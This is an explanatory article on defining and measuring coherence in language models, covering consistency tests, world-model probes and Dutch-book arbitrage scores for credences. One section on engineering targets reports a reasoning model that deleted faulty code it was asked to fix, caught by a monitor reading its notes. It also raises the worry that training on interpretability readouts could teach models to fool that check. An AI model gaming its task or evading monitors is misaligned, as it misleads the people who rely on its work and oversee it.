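# Whether coherence in large language models can be defined, measured and used as an engineering target

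## What the question is and what an answer would need

A thing is coherent when its parts fit together. Researchers apply the word to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in several senses. They may mean that a model's text reads well, that its answers agree with one another, that the probabilities it gives to events obey the rules of probability, or that a single mechanism inside it produces all its answers about a given fact. Some of these senses have exact measures, but others have none. Anyone trying to build a coherent model has to know which sense they want, how to measure it, and whether training the model to score well on that measure would produce the property itself.

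Will Douglas Heaven brought the question to a general readership in January 2026 with an article in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026). Developers who want a model to behave predictably make assumptions about its inner state, and Heaven wrote that this works only if models have something like the mental coherence of most people. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, which makes Claude, doubted that they do. He said "you're talking to Claude and then it wanders off", and that the user is then talking to something else.

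In Batson's example, Claude answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Anthropic's researchers had expected Claude to produce both answers by looking up the banana's colour and comparing it with the colour in the question, but they found that the answers used different pathways. Heaven describes one part of the model for the fact and another for the truth of the statement, while *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes separate components for true and false statements.

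The banana experiment does not support a conclusion as broad as the one in The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, that assuming human-like coherence might be a category error. A model could in principle give answers that always agree while using two pathways, or answers that vary with the wording of the question while using only one. Whether the result matters depends on which kind of coherence is meant.

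### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text it has to go on: the instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever part of the answer already exists. From the context the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j

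T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

Suppose the next token can only be "Yes", with a score of 2, or "No", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so asking the question in ten fresh conversations has about a 4% chance of producing the same answer every time, even though the model hasn't changed. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.88 and the chance of ten identical answers to about 28%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Yes" approaches 1. In longer answers, the variation compounds because each token becomes part of the context for the next, so one unlikely token near the start can change the rest of the answer.

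The probabilities add up to one by construction, but only within a single context. The probabilities of "Yes" after "Will it rain tomorrow?" and after "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" come from two separate runs of the network, and the formula does not constrain how they relate.

The scores depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that a learning algorithm sets in two broad stages. In pretraining, the algorithm runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to make each actual next token more probable. The penalty for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave it. This rewards matching the text, which comes from millions of people who disagree with one another, so a well-pretrained network ought to continue a flat-earther's post as a flat-earther would. Later training rewards whole answers. Developers supply examples of good replies,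 reward replies that people rate highly, and reward solutions that pass a check, such as a program that runs (the "trial-and-error learning" described in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026). MIT Technology Review describes the aim for final answers as text that is readable, personable and nontoxic. In their usual form, both stages score one text at a time, so a contradiction between two conversations does not directly increase the penalty.

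### Looking inside

As the network processes a text, it uses its parameters to compute further numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from the activations how a model arrives at its output. Much of this work involves looking for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that represent something recognisable. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2024 Anthropic used one to find a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every response.

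Amplifying a feature is an intervention, a deliberate change to a model's activations or weights that shows what depends on them. Kamath and colleagues describe a smaller case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for "the opposite of 'small' is" with the word for "big". When the researchers suppressed features for the idea of an opposite, the model began to predict French synonyms of "small". This evidence is causal because the researchers changed a known part of the model and the output changed as a result.

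A probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, gives weaker evidence. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, trained probes on three openly available models to tell whether the model had been instructed to show a trait, such as sycophancy, or given the opposite instruction. Averaged over seven traits, the probes were right about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After an edit designed to erase the trait from the activations, newly trained probes were right about 66% of the time. A softer filter, which only shrank the relevant directions, left accuracy at 89%, since a new probe can compensate by changing its weights. So a probe shows that information can be read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

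A feature must meet further conditions to count as a belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a paper in the philosophy of science, sets four for any internal representation: it should be true where the system can be expected to get things right, fit together with the system's other representations, occur across different subject areas, and typically help to produce the output. Coherence is the second condition, and on this view a system that failed it badly would have no beliefs at all.

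### The senses of coherence

Each of the following has an everyday counterpart.

- Readable text: a letter whose sentences follow from one another, as against a page of disconnected phrases.
- Consistent answers: a receptionist who tells one caller that the clinic opens on Saturdays and the next that it is closed all weekend lacks this.
- Coherent credences, a credence being the probability someone gives to a statement: a person who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of a dry day at 50% has gone wrong somewhere, whatever the weather does.
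- Mutual support: a wet umbrella in the hall, puddles in the street and a forecast of rain make one another more probable. A wet umbrella, the capital of Peru and the price of tin do not contradict one another, but they lend one another no support either.
- Coherent preferences: a diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta, and pasta to soup has no stable choice from the full menu.
- The same result on repetition: a kitchen scale that shows 500 grams and then 430 for the same bag of flour fails here.
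- One internal mechanism per fact: a family that keeps two calendars may have the dentist down for Tuesday in both, and nobody will notice that there are two until someone moves the appointment in only one of them.

The list deliberately leaves out truth because a model's answers can be coherent and still be false. A scale that always reads 70 grams light gives repeatable but wrong results, and the parts of a well-made alibi can be consistent and support one another even if all of them are false.

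### Readable text

Researchers who study steering routinely score text for coherence. Steering shifts a model's activations while it generates text, to strengthen or weaken some trait. If the shift is too large, the output becomes rambling or stops being language at all, so researchers need to know how large a shift they can make. They usually find out by having a second language model, the judge, score each answer against a written rubric.

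*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reproduces a widely copied coherence rubric that Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025. The rubric assigns 0 to text that is not valid English, 50 to an answer that makes some sense but rambles, and 100 to an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question, with no hallucinations (invented content) or other signs of confusion. The judge must ignore correctness, so a completely incorrect answer can still get 100. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. Other papers define coherence differently. *ORBIT* (2026) includes grammar, internal consistency and responsiveness to the question, while *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes fluency, structure and grammaticality. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) has the judge grade from 1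 (incomprehensible) to 5 (excellent) and rescales the grades to 0–1.

Researchers can also use the score to choose how strongly to steer a model. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) computes the score by averaging the integers from 0 to 100 among the judge's twenty most likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the single number the judge would output. The researchers set a threshold between 30 and 60, generate twenty answers at a given steering strength, and reject that strength if more than one answer scores below the threshold. They use a binary search to look for the strongest setting that passes.

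This can flag broken text, but it cannot detect a contradiction between conversations, because the judge sees one answer at a time, with or without the question. Suppose a user asks a model in one conversation whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon, and in the next whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile. The model answers yes both times, each time in a lucid paragraph that deserves a score of 100. Replacing the second answer with an equally lucid one that agrees with the first would leave the scores unchanged, so no calculation on the separate scores could distinguish the contradictory pair from the consistent one. Unless the software carries text over between conversations, the model also has no access to its first answer when it writes the second.

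### Five tests for an engineering target

An engineering target is a quantity that developers try to raise in training or require of a model before they release it. A score can be useful in a research paper and still be a bad target. Five tests distinguish good targets from scores that are useful only for research, and text coherence, the simplest sense on the list, is a convenient example to try them on.

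A definition of coherence has to be precise enough that two careful people applying it to the same output reach the same verdict. The rubric of Chen and colleagues fails this test for a fluent answer that cites a nonexistent book. The answer could score 100 because correctness is irrelevant under the rubric, but the rubric also rules out hallucinations at the top mark. Razdan and Balamurugan noticed this contradiction in the rubric they had been using and rescored 960 saved answers under a corrected one. *Beyond Linear Steering* avoids the problem by requiring only that the text contain "no signs of confusion". Definitions also differ on a grammatical answer that contradicts itself halfway through, which loses marks under the definition in *ORBIT* but need not lose any under one that covers only fluency, structure and grammar.

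The measurement also has to be stable under irrelevant changes. If a score moves when someone rewords the question, changes the layout or swaps one competent judge for another, it partly measures those things. The wording, format, language and surrounding text of a question make up its elicitation context, and someone has to decide beforehand which parts of it should make no difference. New evidence in the context should change an answer, for example, but an extra blank line should not. The evidence that text coherence scores are stable is fairly good. In *ORBIT*, two judge models from different companies scored the same answers, and their coherence scores correlated at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement in pattern. Razdan and Balamurugan, however, report that their judge occasionally gave different scores to identical inputs.

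The score also has to track the property that people care about. Agreement between judges does not establish this, since two models that learned from similar text may miss the same faults, and Razdan and Balamurugan state that no human raters validated their scores. Under the corrected rubric, 872 of the 960 answers received the top mark, and in seven of the twelve comparisons between steering methods every answer did. Those answers may all have been readable, since current models seldom write broken prose unless someone interferes with them, but the score cannot rank answers that all receive the same mark. It also does not measure whether a model's advice would hold up the next day in a different conversation, which someone who relies on that advice presumably wants.

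A measure of coherence should rule out degenerate solutions, which are ways to score perfectly without being coherent. A model that answered every question with "This is a matter on which thoughtful people differ" would score perfectly on fluency and grammar, and only a requirement that answers address the question would catch it. If coherence means avoiding contradiction, a model that always declines to answer scores perfectly. If it means following the rules of probability, a model that gives every statement a credence of 50% satisfies the rule that a statement and its denial must add up to 100%, but it fails when three candidates compete for one job, because their chances of being hired would add up to 150%. The remedy in each case is a stricter measure or a second one alongside it, usually of accuracy. It helps to know in advance how far the test relies on the second measure to exclude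 degenerate solutions.

Finally, the score must still measure coherence after someone has trained a model on it. Training favors any change that raises the score, and raising the score may be easier than making the model more coherent. Even mild selection has some of this effect. Once researchers have tuned the steering strength until nineteen in twenty answers satisfy the judge, a good score from that judge is no longer independent evidence that the text is sound. The danger may be greater with measures taken from inside a model. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentator's blog post about an Anthropic method that translates activations into readable explanations, raises the worry that rewarding benign-looking explanations would teach models to satisfy the reader and so spoil the method as a check. The post reports no experiment to support this.

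Engineers can also use such a measure to find problems without rewarding the model for scoring well on it. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI has a second model read the notes its reasoning models write while working out an answer, and that this exposed a model deleting faulty code it had been asked to repair. The team told the people running the training, who changed the setup to make that kind of cheating harder. The notes may not stay legible, however, because as reasoning models get bigger, training forces their notes to become as efficient as possible, and some are already very terse.

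## Consistent answers to related questions

A contradiction between two conversations, like the one about the Nile and the Amazon, shows up only when someone compares the answers. A set of statements is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. Testing a model for logical consistency therefore means collecting what it asserts in separate conversations and checking whether those statements meet this condition.

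The tester has to decide what counts as an assertion by the model. It could be the answer the model gives at temperature zero, the answer it gives in most of thirty attempts, or any answer whose probability exceeds some threshold. A model that answers "Yes" with probability 0.73 asserts yes under the majority rule, but asserts nothing if the threshold is 0.8. A tester without a rule who draws one answer in each of two conversations will get conflicting answers from this model 39% of the time, even when the question is identical.

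The tester also needs background assumptions. The two claims about rivers conflict only because two things can't each be longer than the other. Checking answers in pairs can also miss contradictions. If a model says that the Nile is longer than the Amazon, the Amazon is longer than the Yangtze and the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, any two of these claims could be true together, but not all three.

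In practice, researchers test particular relations between a few answers. If a model answers that Madrid is the capital of Spain, it should give the same answer when the question is reworded (paraphrase). It should label the statement "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" false (negation) and "Barcelona is not the capital of Spain" true, since that follows from its first answer (entailment). If it has given Madrid as an example of a European capital, it should later classify Madrid as one (agreement between producing an example and judging it).

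### Paraphrase, negation and entailment

*Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering* (Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti, 2025) defines coherence only as giving equivalent answers to equivalent questions. Lauriola and colleagues asked four models (Mixtral-8x7B, Llama2-70b and two others, all now old) differently worded versions of the same factual questions, and found that several struggled to answer consistently.

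The text around a question can matter as much as its wording. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence in front of each question. For example, they put a remark that artists may release an EP in any year in front of a question about which EP Rosalía released in 2019. They drew 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and gave a question a higher stability score the less its distribution of answers changed. Stable answers were more often correct. On a set of arithmetic word problems, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stability score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 92% of the time, averaged over 16 models. On high-school statistics the figure was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The score can also miss instability, because it pools the answers from all the altered prompts. A model could answer the bare question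 yes or no with equal probability, but always say yes after half of the added sentences and always say no after the other half. It would still score perfectly, because its pooled answers would match its original ones.

Rewording reduces consistency more when it changes the logical form of a problem. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions each for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. In one family, the first question states that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The second replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The other three ask whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet, whether the ground is not wet, and, in the passive voice, whether the ground is made wet.

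GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. If it had made errors independently and equally often on every version, it would have got about 95% of the families right, so the reformulations must have caused most of the failures. It handled the passive voice correctly in 98.7% of the families where that version applied, double negation in 84.6% and the contrapositive in 72.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 got 86.9% of families fully right, and o4-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, got 96.9%.

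Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if every answer is correct, so a model can't score well by replying "Cannot be determined" to everything. But the score also partly measures accuracy, because a model that faithfully expressed one mistaken view in all five versions would count as inconsistent.

Negation looks much harder for models in open questions than in yes-or-no ones. GPT-5.4-mini handled the simple negated version correctly in 94.6% of Gu and Chen's families. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on open questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any other city is a reasonable reply. When the models had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer to the negated one in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, the models repeated the answer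 that the question had just excluded. Among six openly available models, repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. Experiments on those models' activations suggested that the networks handle "not" by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favourite alternative, such as Paris, and that they repeat the original answer when the suppression is too weak.

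Some of these failures may be misreadings. A person asked "What is never the capital of India?" might well assume the wording was a mistake and answer New Delhi, without holding contradictory beliefs. Yoon and colleagues had three people judge whether the negation applied to the whole of the original question in a sample of 240 negated questions, and all three agreed on only 77% of them.

Nobody can require a model to accept everything that follows from what it has accepted, because the consequences are endless. Accepting that Madrid is in Spain, for example, also commits it to "Madrid is in Spain or in Peru" and "Madrid is in Spain or in Chad". Tests of entailment therefore use short steps, such as from accepting a new answer to rejecting the old one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that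 cures a made-up disease, and then continued the training with a different answer. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they still said yes to the old one as well as the new. The later training text had never stated that the old answer was wrong. Accepting both answers is a contradiction for a fact like a capital city, but not necessarily for a cure, since a disease can have two.

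Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, write demands of this kind as logical formulas and calculate how probable it is that a model satisfies them. Suppose a model accepts a statement with probability p and its paraphrase with probability q. The paraphrase demand holds if the model accepts both or neither:

P(demand holds) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

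With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A model that accepted or rejected each statement by coin toss would score 0.5, so Richardson and colleagues subtract the chance level and divide by 1 minus that level, which gives (0.74 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.48. The correction matters more for entailment. The rule "if the model accepts A, it accepts B" fails in only one of the four possible combinations, so coin tosses satisfy it 75% of the time.

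The formula treats the two acceptances as independent events, so it penalises uncertainty as well as disagreement. A model that gives both wordings exactly 0.7 has treated them identically, but its corrected score is only 0.16. Richardson and colleagues found that current models that had only been pretrained did poorly on their tests, and that larger models satisfied some of the formulas less often than smaller ones.

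### Producing an example and judging it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that can define a concept can also use it. A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers questions that would establish understanding in a person but gets the concept wrong elsewhere. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to write in one, it produced words that did not rhyme. When asked about those words, it seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme. Seven models were tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and they defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example, 40% of those that involved editing one, and just over a quarter of those that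 involved classifying one.

Failures like these could come from a stable misunderstanding. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way and approve of the results. Alternatively, the model might apply one notion of the concept when writing and another when judging. To distinguish these explanations, Mancoridis and colleagues asked a model to generate either an instance or a non-instance of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, then asked the same model in a fresh query whether the output was an instance. A model with a stable misunderstanding would pass this test because it would judge the output by the same notion it used to write it.

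The incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and a score of 1 means agreement no better than chance, because guessing would produce a mismatch half the time.

| Model | Incoherence score | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 9.5% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% |
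| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2.0% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% |

A model's output and its later verdict on that output can disagree even if the model has a single representation of the idea, although Mancoridis and colleagues conclude from such mismatches that models contain conflicting ones. A person can draw a horse badly and see that it doesn't look like a horse without having two notions of a horse. Producing a solution is often harder than checking one, as Davidson and colleagues point out. A model that writes one token at a time may fail to produce a rhyme that it would recognise. The test doesn't identify the cause of the disagreement, but the disagreement is enough to worry anyone who relies on a model to review its own work.

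What a model says also need not fully match what it approves. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) considers a speaker who finds several replies acceptable but prefers some of them. Such a speaker can coherently and readily approve some replies that it will rarely give.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) extended the test to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with 491 concepts and 3,951 trials. Their scale reverses the earlier one, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The models averaged 0.89 at recognising their own valid examples and 0.67 at recognising their own invalid ones. In another test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 on valid examples but 0.13 on this test, with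 a standard error of 0.16, which is indistinguishable from chance.

They then compared consistency with errors that physicians had confirmed in models' answers to realistic clinical cases. The more consistent models reproduced more of these errors, even after the analysis adjusted for benchmark performance. This may be compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that consistent answers were more likely to be right, because the two studies measured different kinds of consistency. Wu and colleagues measured whether answers stayed stable when irrelevant text changed, and related that to whether particular answers were correct. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured whether a model endorses its own output, and mainly compared one model with another. A model that reliably endorses its output will also endorse its mistakes. With only ten models, the clinical result could also reflect some other difference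 between them.

### The world a model's answers imply

A model can contradict itself when giving directions. Suppose two routes lead to the same street corner, and the model treats "go east" as possible after one route but not after the other. Its answers imply both that a street runs east from that corner and that none does. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to test models in any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street network or a board game. A consistent model must allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that reach the same state, and different continuations after sequences that reach different states, though the difference may appear only many moves later.

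Checking one move at a time can miss both kinds of failure. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are seldom full.

For their main experiment, they used records of taxi rides in Manhattan, whose street map had 4,580 intersections. They turned routes between intersections into sequences of compass directions and trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from slightly perturbed shortest routes, and a third from random routes. All three did very well by the usual standard. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and between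 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid.

The networks failed when Vafa and colleagues tested whether different routes to the same place led to the same permitted continuations. The continuations matched for only about half of the states in the network trained on random wanderings, and for about a tenth in the one trained on shortest routes. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-wandering network's directions, keeping to Manhattan's real streets until a direction forced them to add another. The map contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional slips don't explain this, because the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one when they added random errors to correct directions at the network's own error rate.

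The incoherence hurt performance in practice, though not for every network. When random detours replaced 1% of the turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% detours it fell to 8%. The random-wandering network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were detours, even though its map was impossible. Its training routes had covered far more of the streets, which apparently mattered more than having a single coherent map.

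Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible, and scored 0.21 out of 1. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 0.53. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the scores depend on a threshold. In the street experiment, for example, a direction counted as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%, so a shift from 1.1% to 0.9% could create a contradiction. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a test that doesn't use them.

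In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The best-fitting formula was different for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

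Vafa and colleagues infer that the network relies on separate rules of thumb instead of one law. Part of the failure may have a simpler cause. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the trajectories may have contained little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's formula. This would help explain why the network estimated the force poorly, but it is a weaker explanation for the five unrelated laws. Their results on the board game Othello are easier to interpret because the moves determine the board completely. There, networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, so they had often learned only enough about the board to choose a legal move.

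### When contradicting oneself is reasonable

All of these tests count contradictions as faults, but the preface paradox, a philosophical puzzle about rational belief, suggests that some are reasonable. An author has checked each of the 100 claims in her book and is 99% sure of each one. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. So she writes in the preface that the book contains at least one mistake. Her 101 assertions cannot all be true, but it is hard to say what she should have done differently.

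Suppose a writer's book makes 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, and she takes a quiz that asks whether each claim is true and whether the book contains a mistake. If she answers yes to all 101 questions, she contradicts herself but can expect 99.63 correct answers. Her best consistent option is to answer no to the last question, which lowers her expected score to 99.37. Asserting only claims she is more sure of doesn't remove the problem in a longer book, because 1,000 claims at 99.9% each also have about a 37% chance of all being true. She could avoid the contradiction by stating how confident she is instead of answering yes or no, since 99% confidence in each claim is consistent with 63% confidence that the book contains a mistake.

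Some contradictions are still errors despite the paradox. If several statements cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. The author meets this condition because she gives 100 statements a 1% chance of being false and one a 37% chance, for a total of 1.37. A model that is 90% sure that the Nile is longer than the Amazon and 90% sure of the reverse does not meet it, because the total is only 0.2. A model also fails if it is 90% sure of each of three claims that river A is longer than B, B is longer than C, and C is longer than A, since the total is 0.3.

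A consistency score should therefore look for conflicts within small groups of confident answers, not test whether all of a model's answers could be true together. Any model that answers thousands of questions and also tells its users that it sometimes makes mistakes is in the author's position. It could meet the stricter standard more easily by claiming to be infallible.

### How the choice of questions sets the score

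The share of groups in which a model gets every answer right depends on the size of the groups. If a model gets each question wrong 1% of the time, independently, it will get every answer right in about 95% of groups of five but only 82% of groups of twenty.

The effect of step-by-step reasoning can depend on the kind of question. Gu and Chen tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and with reasoning effort set to high, and it scored 86.6% both times. But on questions about "all" and "some", reasoning lowered its score from 92% to 20%, mostly because it answered "Cannot be determined" when the premises did determine the answer. On the remaining questions, it scored 97.7% with reasoning and 85.7% without. Which setting scores higher can therefore depend on how many "all" and "some" questions the test contains.

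The ranking of models can also change from one test to another. In a second procedure, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answer them, and grade its own answers. On the same scale, where 1 is chance and lower is better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score of the nine models at 0.36, though it was second worst in the earlier test of judging its own examples. The best model in the earlier test, o3-mini, scored 0.66 in this one.

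Every statement has endless paraphrases and consequences, so there is no neutral set of questions from which to draw a fair sample. Developers who want to use consistency as a target have to choose questions based on what the model is for. For a clinic's booking assistant, they might collect all the ways patients ask whether the clinic is open on Saturday, including "You're not closed at the weekend, are you?"

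## Probabilities that cannot be exploited

The author in the preface paradox can escape contradiction by saying how confident she is, but stated levels of confidence can also be inconsistent with each other. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and a dry day 50% would consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents fair for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bettor who sells her both tickets collects $1.20, pays out $1 whether or not it rains, and keeps 20 cents.

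A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced by the agent's own credences, that loses the agent money whatever happens. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that credences over finitely many events fit some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. If the credences fit a distribution, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under it, and so does any combination of bets, which means no combination can lose the agent money in every outcome. If the credences fit no distribution, there is always a combination that loses the agent money in every outcome.

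Andrews (*Revealed Rationality*, 2026) argues that this second half makes the theorem useful for testing language models. If a model's answers about a set of events allow no Dutch book, no further test of those answers can find a violation of the probability rules. The tester also doesn't need to know which events happened. Andrews proposes similar tests for choices, based on theorems that also hold in both directions.

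### The size of the guaranteed profit

To compare models, a tester needs to know how incoherent each model's credences are, as well as whether they are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure this with arbitrage profit, the largest profit per unit staked that someone could guarantee by placing hypothetical bets against the model's credences.

The calculation starts from a list of the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. Let M(i,j) be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, let p(i) be the model's credence in event i, and let b(i) be the stake on that event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. Then:

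arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σ b(i) × (M(i,j) − p(i)) ], with Σ |b(i)| ≤ 1

The bettor chooses the stakes that maximise the profit in the worst outcome, within the cap on total stakes. Without the cap, anyone with a Dutch book could double the profit by doubling the bets. Finding these stakes is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. In the rain example, the best plan is to sell half of each ticket, for a profit of 0.10.

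The same number measures how far the credences are from being coherent. If π is a probability distribution over the outcomes and q(i) is the probability it gives to event i, then:

arbitrage profit = min over π of [ max over i of |q(i) − p(i)| ]

So a profit of 0.10 means that moving each credence by at most 10 percentage points would make them coherent, in this case at 60% and 40%. The two formulas agree because the bet can be treated as a contest between the bettor and an opponent who picks π to minimize the bettor's average profit. The minimax theorem implies that the value of this contest is the same whichever side moves first. If the opponent moves first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between q(i) and p(i), so the opponent makes the largest gap as small as possible. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) traces the equivalence to statistical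 work published in 2002 and 2015.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a particularly incoherent set of answers. A model put the probability that a stock would fall the next day by less than one standard deviation at 0.4000, the probability that it would rise by less than one at 0.3833, and the probability of one or the other at 0.8167. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. At these prices, a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the smaller ranges and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range, which brings in 0.0334/3, or about 0.0111. If the return falls in either range, her winning ticket covers what she owes on the one she sold. If it falls outside both, she neither receives nor owes anything, so she keeps the 0.0111 in every case. The nearest coherent probabilities are about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, each 0.0111 away from the model's.

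### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. They showed the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The models had to give a probability for each event to four decimal places. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

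GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released shortly before the sample period, received 345,500 of the study's 365,100 queries. Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.0021, so shifting each answer by about a fifth of a percentage point would, on average, have made the answers coherent. The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimals can produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so the incoherence was real, but it was too small to matter to most people who want a forecast.

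The other 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered each question once, and all had higher mean profits than GPT-OSS-120B. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.1994. For comparison, a model that answered 50% to all 14 questions would score 0.25, because its four separate ranges would add up to 200%. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen GPT-OSS-120B for the main experiments partly because it had looked coherent in earlier trials on other data. They ran every model at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may not hold for models that get more time to reason.

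The models differed much less in accuracy than in arbitrage profit, which varied by a factor of about 100. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. The models' scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Part of this contrast comes from the measures. If an event has a true probability p and a model forecasts q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects the unpredictability of the market, which no forecaster can remove, and an error of 0.02 adds only 0.0004 through the second.

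The two rankings nonetheless agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Some of them were trained on text written after the sample period, which may have improved their accuracy.

### Linked events

Andrews and Sarkar next asked about two stocks at once, adding the 16 combinations of a range for one stock with a range for the other. This raised the mean arbitrage profit by 0.0024 over the profit from separate questions about each stock. Some increase was to be expected, since adding events can never lower the profit when the bettor is free to ignore them.

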